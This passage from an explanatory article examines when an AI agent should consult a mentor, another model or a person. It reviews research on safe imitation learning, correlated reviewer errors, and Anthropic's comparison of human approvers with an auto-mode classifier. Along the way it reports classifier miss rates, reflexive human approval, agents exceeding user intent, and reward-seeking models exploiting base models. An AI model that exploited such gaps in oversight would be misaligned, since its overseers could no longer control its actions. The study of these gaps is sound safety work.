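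The check must not cause too many queries. Each stored answer makes the area around it familiar for one action, so the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar places. With one measurement and a limit of 0.0001, covering the range takes on the order of 10,000 queries. The full argument is harder, because two stored cases can be very close together if the mentor acted differently in them.

### Doing a job as well as avoiding disaster

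An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve very little. In Plaut and Russell's next paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent must also earn rewards, and its actions change what happens next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

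Some theories avoid this problem by comparing the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly well, since no action there is better than any other. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same point but runs separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the difference counts against the agent at every later step.

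Plaut and colleagues start with any program that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees all of them, and let it learn from a random sample instead. They then add the check for unfamiliar situations, which limits the risk of catastrophe. Finally, they prove that this safety guarantee also limits the loss of reward, by treating drift away from the situations the mentor would have reached as the harm to avoid. If the total extra risk over the run is at most 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the reward available over all *T* steps.

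This gives the agent sublinear regret in total reward, so its average reward per step approaches or exceeds the mentor's. The number of queries is also sublinear, and both grow no faster than *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The agent never starts over, and it may face an unlimited number of different situations. The regret bound for Kosoy's earlier agent covers only a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of situations.

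The three-stage version also asks fewer questions than the 2024 algorithm, in exchange for slightly more risk. The table compares them over 100 million steps:

| Measurements per situation | 2024: extra risk over the run | 2024: share of steps with a query | 2025: extra risk over the run | 2025: share of steps with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 16% | 5% | 5% |
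| 10 | 42% | 65% | 43% | 43% |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large, so they are useful only for comparing the rates. More measurements make both algorithms much worse, because the agent needs far more stored cases to cover the possible situations. The 2025 version needs 100 million steps with one measurement, but 10^44 steps with ten, to reduce queries to 1% of steps.

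### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distances between situations. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, the agent takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these models is best.

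Suppose the agent has three world-models for the old orders table, and measures results from 0 to 1:

| World-model | Probability | Result if it deletes the table | Result if it keeps the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the table | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A yearly report needs it | 8% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| An auditor will ask for it | 2% | 0.1 | 0.7 |

On average, deleting the table is worth 0.82 and keeping it 0.70, so an ordinary agent would delete it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two worlds. The worst result across them is 0.1 for deleting and 0.7 for keeping, so the agent keeps the table. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first world and deletes the table.

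A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step, it draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities. It then compares three numbers:

- *X* is the result it would expect if that mentor acted in that world.
- *Y* is the worst-case result of its own best plan.
- *Z* is a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2.

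The agent hands the decision to the mentor if

*X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0.

The agent asks when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan it can think of might end in the worst possible result. In the example, *Y* is 0.7. If the agent draws a mentor who deletes the table in a world where nobody uses it, *X* is 0.9, and there is a 10% chance that *Z* is small enough for the agent to ask. Unlike the basic cost rule, this rule doesn't include a penalty for asking.

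#### Why the questions become rare

Each time the agent asks, it sees what the mentor does and what happens next. If the mentor's approach earns more than the agent's own plan, the plausible world-models eventually all predict this, and even the most pessimistic one predicts a good result from copying the mentor. *Y* therefore catches up with *X*, and the agent asks less and less often.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent queries the mentor approaches zero, and that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the action with the higher reward more than half the time.

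#### Leaving the first time to the mentor

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With a high enough β, the agent is very unlikely to cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a program with limited time and memory could recognise it.

To see why, suppose we copy the true world-model and change only what happens if the company's backups ever disappear: all rewards are zero from then on. Until the backups disappear, both models make the same predictions, so experience can't rule out the copy. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the plausible worlds. Deleting the backups then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

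If the copy starts with probability *w*, the chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

This is 99% when *w* = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, but it drops to zero when β = 0.999, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. In practice nobody knows *w*, which makes it hard to tell whether β is high enough. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can help, because the agent then starts with more confidence in the true world-model.

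The agent treats good surprises just like bad ones. For example, it is as reluctant to try a new way of repairing a fault as it is to be the first to delete the backups.

#### Putting a number on the handovers

Cohen and Hutter prove what happens eventually but not how long it takes. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give rates for a simpler agent, which can have several mentors. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it treats a terrible reward of −*M* as possible. Once it regularly gets good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss.

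This agent hands over to a mentor whenever its predicted result is −1 or lower. If *M* is 100 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 2% chance of getting −100 forever is enough to trigger a handover. The expected number of these safety handovers has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs, but the limit can be large. It is about 138,000 if *M* is 100, each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before it, and the agent starts by giving the true world-model a one-in-a-million probability.

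The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times so that it can learn from the mentor. The expected number of steps spent on these turns grows like *T*^(2/3) log *T*, so their share of all steps approaches zero, but it can do so very slowly. With the same weight of 0.99, each random turn lasts about 230 steps by the millionth step, and a mentor is in control about 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, a mentor is in control about 4% of the time.

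### How realistic are the assumptions?

All these agents need a mentor who answers every query immediately. A company might manage this for a while, but a person's time is limited, and the agent asks most at the beginning, when almost every situation is unfamiliar. If the accountant is on holiday, the theorems don't cover what the agent should do while it waits.

The mentor also has to be safe. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent with no regret still has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes job safely, it may be better not to use an AI system for it. A mentor may also have to take over partway through something the agent has started, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether a mentor can remain safe after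 taking over from another policy needs study.

None of these results requires the mentor to be the best at the job. Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The mentor also doesn't need to recognise every dangerous plan the agent might propose, as long as they would act safely themselves.

#### Cases that only look familiar

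Plaut and colleagues' algorithms need an accurate measure of how similar two situations are. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an accurate measure would have to treat the two as very different.

The old orders table is a harder case. If the agent's measurements leave out the January report, the table looks like others the mentor has already deleted, and the agent deletes it without asking. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because local generalization fails for those measurements. The agent needs to tell reliably when a case is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need to know *G* or how to describe every situation in numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing unfamiliar cases reliably remains a major open problem.

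Cohen and Hutter avoid this assumption, but they require the agent's world-models to include the true world from the start. They can meet this requirement by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then no computer could run the agent.

#### Too much to compute

Even the simpler algorithms can require too much computation. With a million steps, one measurement and a class of policies with VC dimension 5, the 2024 algorithm's list of candidates has a guaranteed upper limit of about 10^28. The 2025 version also needs such a list and, according to its paper, isn't ready for practical use. The paper suggests finding ways to avoid writing out the list, and giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions so that it asks about fewer situations.

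Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. They hope neural networks could approximate it, and say experiments are needed to find out whether it can be both safe and useful.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, the base model can't rule out actions that no person would take, so it gives them some probability, and the reward-seeking model can exploit this. The researchers found signs of this in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, and described the result as bad but not catastrophic.

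Their proposed solution is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). One setting makes it resemble the person more closely but keeps it asking for longer. The imitator requires too much computation to run exactly, so the experiment with Mixtral tested only the problem, not the solution.

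## Choosing which model to consult

The agents in the last section learned from a mentor who always answered and acted safely. In everyday work, the easiest reviewer to reach is a language model, which replies in seconds. The agent could ask a fresh session of its own model, a model from another company, or several models at once. The choice depends on how skilled each reviewer is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the others.

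Suppose an agent judges 90% of tables correctly and consults two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time. A bare opinion from either one is worth nothing to the agent, because both are less reliable than it is. But the agent can keep its own answer unless both reviewers disagree with it. If all three err independently, this rule

- corrects a mistake in 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 7.2% of cases, and
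- spoils a right answer in 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.0% of cases.

The agent's accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%. A single reviewer would have to be right 95% of the time to help as much, so in this example independence makes up for a ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

Now suppose the two reviewers are copies of each other and always give the same answer. Whenever one disagrees with the agent, both do, so the agent switches its answer. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, and it can avoid that drop only by ignoring both reviewers.

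Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these extremes. If two reviewers have error rates *a* and *b*, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (share of cases both get wrong − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

This is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same cases. For the two reviewers above, it affects the agent's accuracy as follows:

| Correlation between the reviewers' errors | Both reviewers wrong | Agent's accuracy if it switches when both disagree |
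|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 93.2% |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.6 | 9.9% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 85.0% |

The agent does better alone when the correlation is above about 0.51. The table's figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent of the agent's. If the agent makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and both reviewers make the same six of them, no voting rule can raise its accuracy above 94%.

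### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

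| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if both picked at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if the same company made both models | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

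Picking a reviewer from another company therefore reduces the overlap in errors only a little. The most accurate models, which a designer would most like to use, share more errors than average, even when different companies made them. Models can also be more alike than their brand names suggest. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public sign of a connection between them.

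Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the other wrong ones. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Even two models that always choose the same wrong answer when both err might seldom err on the same question.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models err on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. It was 0.44 for models from the same family, but the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

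In the two-reviewer example, a correlation of 0.39 would give the agent an accuracy of 91.2%, barely better than acting alone. A correlation of 0.60 would make it worse.

### Taking a vote

Adding more models doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

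With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, style of prompt or training seed did not remove the shared errors. (The formula describes how far averaging reduces noise, so it is only a rough guide to how accurate a vote will be.)

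Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time on the first set. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with other members', raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.46.

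A test on Colombian law shows the same pattern with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

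The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75. But with 15 independent models of that accuracy, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, since the worst scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. A high figure of this kind is therefore no reason to expect that a cleverer way of combining the answers would find the right one. Manrique and colleagues read too much into it when they take it to mean that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't extract them.

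An agent with a fixed budget usually does better by asking the best available model once than by polling many. The designer has to know which model is best at the task, and finding out requires some cases with known answers. If there are none, a vote among several models is a reasonable fallback.

### A fresh session, a different model or a stronger one

The easiest reviewer to set up is a fresh session of the agent's own model. It has the same training, but it starts without the agent's earlier reasoning and can concentrate on one claim. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons this can work. For example, two attempts at a task may produce different figures, which alerts the checker to a problem missed in both attempts. The checker can then take steps the first session skipped, such as looking up a source or redoing a calculation.

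*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model gains from different checkers, using 37 open models and nine kinds of problem, from Sudoku to social science. One model solves a problem and another accepts or rejects the solution. If the checker rejects it, the solver tries again. The gain is the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the solver's accuracy without a checker.

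Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the checker accepts 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90.5% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 10.5 points. If the checker accepts 80% of wrong solutions, the gain falls to 2.6 points.

The gains from checking were largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions the more their own solutions resembled those of the model being checked. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's,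 but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The advantage of pairing a checker with a solver from another family could also come partly from differences in strength, since the solvers outside a strong checker's family are mostly weaker than it is.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every checker it tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers to questions about medical images than those of other models. Checkers were not told which model wrote each answer. To separate shared errors from general leniency, the comparison adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

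#### When the reviewer is weaker

A reviewer from another model family can do harm if it is worse at the task. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed and corrected each other's programs. Claude was the stronger programmer. Its reviews raised the share of Codex's programs that passed their tests by 18.1 percentage points, while Codex's reviews of its own programs raised it by 12.9. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, the results were significantly worse than when Claude worked alone.

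*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker in that test, could not find the errors in stronger models' solutions. All three checkers found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's own solutions.

A weaker reviewer is safer if it can only raise concerns. GitHub (2026) sells a coding agent with a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a GPT model when the agent runs on Claude and a Claude model when the agent runs on GPT. According to GitHub, Rubber Duck gives the agent a short list of doubts and possible oversights so the agent can check each one before changing any code.

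#### Song's experiment

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked how best to spend two reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 files in Korean, made up of short programs, technical tutorials and scripts for talks, and then planted five errors in each. The reviewers saw only the finished files:

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
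| Claude Opus 4.6 once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two sessions of Claude, but not significantly more than two sessions of GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. One failed session reduced the GPT-5.4 comparison to 29 files, on which the mixed pair found 82 errors. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews combined. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

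Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Claude's review found 56 and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in both, for a total of 85. But if the two had found errors independently, the overlap would have been about 24 and the total about 96. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no better than a fresh session of Claude.

The best reviewer depended on the kind of file. Song scored each reviewer on a scale that combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. Claude's fresh sessions scored higher than the best outside reviewer on programs (40.7% to 37.2%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% to 42.1%). Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, such as flagging a real tool as nonexistent.

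This is thin evidence for a general rule. The paper is a single-author preprint with 30 files, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's raw output. The headline comparison uses Claude's best run, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the others. A program matched complaints to planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. In Claude's best run, 20 of its 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found.

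Lu and colleagues' study is much larger and also favours consulting a model from a different family, which makes the general direction of Song's result more believable. A stronger model from another family seems the best choice when one is available. If the agent is already the strongest model, the choice is less clear, because a fresh session of the same model may find little and a weaker outside model may make good work worse. In that case, the agent probably gains more from asking an outside model for specific objections it can check.

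### What agreement and disagreement tell the agent

In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and the shared answer was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it looks. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about once in 5,000 questions instead of once in 11.

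This matters most for decisions that require near certainty. The agent that should delete a table only if it is more than 99.6% sure would not reach that level of confidence by polling a panel like Kohli's.

Disagreement helps identify cases worth checking, though it can't show which side is wrong. In the earlier example of correlated errors, where the agent and the reviewer are each right 80% of the time, the agent is wrong in half of the cases where they disagree, compared with a fifth of all cases. But checking only the disagreements would miss 12 of the agent's 20 mistakes, because the reviewer gives the same wrong answer.

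A second model's doubts are also not always more informative than the agent's own uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares the two by asking how often a wrong answer gets a more worrying score than a right one. When a model that was right 39% of the time had a checker that was right 66% of the time, the best signal from the checker ranked the pair correctly 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the first model's own uncertainty. When the two models' accuracies were 59% and 67%, the first model's own uncertainty did better, at 82% compared with 75%. (These were small models with about seven billion parameters.)

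Approval from a reviewer who accepts nearly everything is weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed pairs of programs, one correct and one based on a false assumption. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. If a program has an 80% chance of being correct, and a reviewer accepts every correct program and 85% of wrong ones, the reviewer's approval raises that chance to only 82.5%.

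### Measuring shared errors on one's own cases

Published correlations come from exam questions and may not apply to a company's database. A designer can measure shared errors directly by giving the agent and each possible reviewer the same past cases with known answers. The answers must be known because models can also agree by making the same mistakes. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, found that two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 cases, and warned that this measures consistency, not accuracy.

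Suppose the agent is wrong on 20 of 200 past tables, and the designer is choosing between two reviewers:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong answers shared with the agent | 12 | 4 |
| Correlation with the agent's errors | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Agent's mistakes it objects to | 8 | 16 |
| Agent's right answers it objects to | 18 | 32 |

If the agent had to adopt the reviewer's answer, neither reviewer would help, because both make more mistakes than the agent. But suppose every objection leads to a $10 check that settles the question, and each mistake would cost $500. Reviewer A then saves 8 × $500 − 26 × $10 = $3,740. Reviewer B, though less accurate, saves 16 × $500 − 48 × $10 = $7,520, about twice as much.

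Kohli found that the estimate of independent votes stabilizes after about 200 questions, averaged over 36 pairs of models, each wrong on roughly a third of the questions. An accurate agent makes far fewer mistakes to learn from. Reviewer A caught 8 of 20 mistakes, and the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 19% to 64%. The designer can narrow this range by adding more of the agent's known mistakes, as long as they don't use the enlarged sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong overall. They can also plant errors, but these may be easier or harder to find than the agent's own.

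### When a test or a document is the better check

Sometimes no choice of model will help, because every model lacks the same fact. Two of the hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned a government resolution whose text the models did not have, and another concerned a court ruling that was too recent for them to know. At most one of the 15 models answered each of these questions correctly. Asking more models would not have helped, but consulting the documents would probably have settled the questions.

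The January report is a similar case, since no model can find it in 90 days of logs. The agent would do better to check the accountant's written procedures, or logs that cover a full year.

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a model can verify a solution more easily than find one. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes moments to check. Checking helped less with questions of fact, because the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. For those questions, a source document can supply facts that a second model may not know.

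A test that runs the program is often better than either opinion. If the agent wants to know whether a change breaks a report, it can run the report on a copy of the database, and the result doesn't depend on any model's training. But the agent can only run reports it knows about. It may also base the test on the same misunderstanding as its program, so that the test passes even though both are wrong. A different model can help by writing the test from the original request, without seeing the agent's program.

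## Relying on human reviewers

Some decisions need a person, because no test or second model can give the owner's permission or supply a fact that only the accountant knows. The calculations so far used a fixed accuracy for each reviewer, such as 97%, but a person's accuracy depends partly on how often the agent asks.

### Why reviewers stop checking

People get used to requests that turn out to be harmless. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares approvals to alarms in an emergency room. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions all day to start well too, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *When a Permitted Action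 Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites similar findings from studies in 2010 and 2012, in which few users paid attention to the permissions an app asked for, and people readily accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar.

This is made worse because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous, and each request takes a minute to read properly. The owner then spends more than eight hours reading for each dangerous request she finds. If she approves everything unread, she is still right 99.8% of the time, so months may pass before anything goes wrong. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking AI output less when the stakes seemed low or time was short, which can be sensible. But some had also stopped checking properly without noticing at the time.

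Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that leaves out important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, because such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. An owner who sees only a command to delete the old orders table can't tell that the agent's evidence covers just 90 days.

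### Anthropic's comparison of people with a classifier

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands. In its newer "auto mode", a classifier built on a language model checks risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tested both methods before making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It reports the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

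A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would block the same commands. The results were as follows, with some of the cells worked out by subtraction:

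| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked only the commands that the classifier allowed, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers who got through 50 prompts in a session may be the ones who click quickly anyway, which could explain part of the decline.

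In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The swapped prompts are much better evidence, since all of them should have been refused. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well users spot danger.

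The experiment probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands when their own work is at risk. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they were paid to complete a coding task. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier doesn't succeed that way, since it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. However, that test used the March version.

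Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

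#### Independent results

People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In one condition, 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions by hand. They refused 142 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, or about 60%, which is over four times the rate in Anthropic's test. The two experiments used different people, actions and settings, so neither figure is a general measure of human accuracy. A designer who needs to know how well a particular company's reviewers work has to test them there, for example by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse.

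The classifier's accuracy also varies a lot with the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026, before Anthropic's August changes, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of tasks that deliberately leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. The classifier missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They say the result reflects a different kind of workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's own figures. The 89% from the August experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous, therefore shouldn't be taken as the classifier's accuracy on ambiguous requests.

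The software developer Simon Willison agrees with Anthropic that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But Willison (2026) points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

### The dispute over human approval

People who defend human approval usually start from accountability. *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, summarises a 2025 conference talk whose speaker argued that agents don't bear responsibility when something fails, and that complex systems need deliberate points where a person checks the result before the system continues. After a series of outages in its online shop, Amazon itself began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code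 change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Defenders can also point out that a user who asks an agent to "clean up the database" knows whether she meant to include old orders, while anyone else has to infer it. Anthropic's March version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that the classifier usually detected the danger in these cases, and that the hard part was judging whether the user had consented.

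Brandwine accepts that people must be accountable but doesn't think repeated approvals achieve this. He wants "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. When an agent's own script takes a service down, whoever deployed the agent is held responsible, even though nobody approved the script. According to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, Amazon would keep human approval for the moments that strictly require it. An agent that sorts documents could work fairly freely, while one that can delete databases or transfer money would have much tighter limits.

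Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs AWS's work on agents, says in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that people should set the guardrails and take responsibility for the outcomes, and leave the repetitive work to agents. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do.

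The critics seem to be right about accountability. An owner who approves her two-hundredth request of the day without reading it adds her name to the log, but she hasn't checked anything. IBM calls this kind of oversight "liability laundering", according to The Next Web. The argument from intent is harder to answer, because a person can't write down all her intentions in advance. In the experiment with 34 manual reviewers, another group first wrote policies for what the agent could do. In the initial sample of 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the manual reviewers. A company's security team would probably write better rules than these participants did, but setting guardrails is clearly not an easy substitute for asking.

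The two sides disagree less about large, irreversible decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production systems. It said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

### Matching approval to the action

A company can cut the number of requests by requiring approval according to how much harm an action could do and how easily somebody could undo it. For a database agent, the tiers might look like this:

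| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake** | Rename a column in a practice copy: the agent goes ahead and logs the change | Delete last week's test results: the agent goes ahead, and somebody checks a sample of such deletions |
| **A lot at stake** | Change a setting in the live payment system: one person approves | Delete the old orders table: the owner approves, and a second person confirms |

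AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a similar scheme. Agents can read data freely, need one person's approval for low-risk changes, and face stricter checks for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS advises using fixed rules to sort actions into these tiers, since a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent might misjudge the risk.

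The agent can sometimes move an action to a lower tier by making it reversible. If it renames the old orders table for a month instead of deleting it, a mistake might break a report, but someone could restore the name in a few minutes. One person's approval may then be enough. However, a month's trial in June wouldn't reveal that the January report needs the table.

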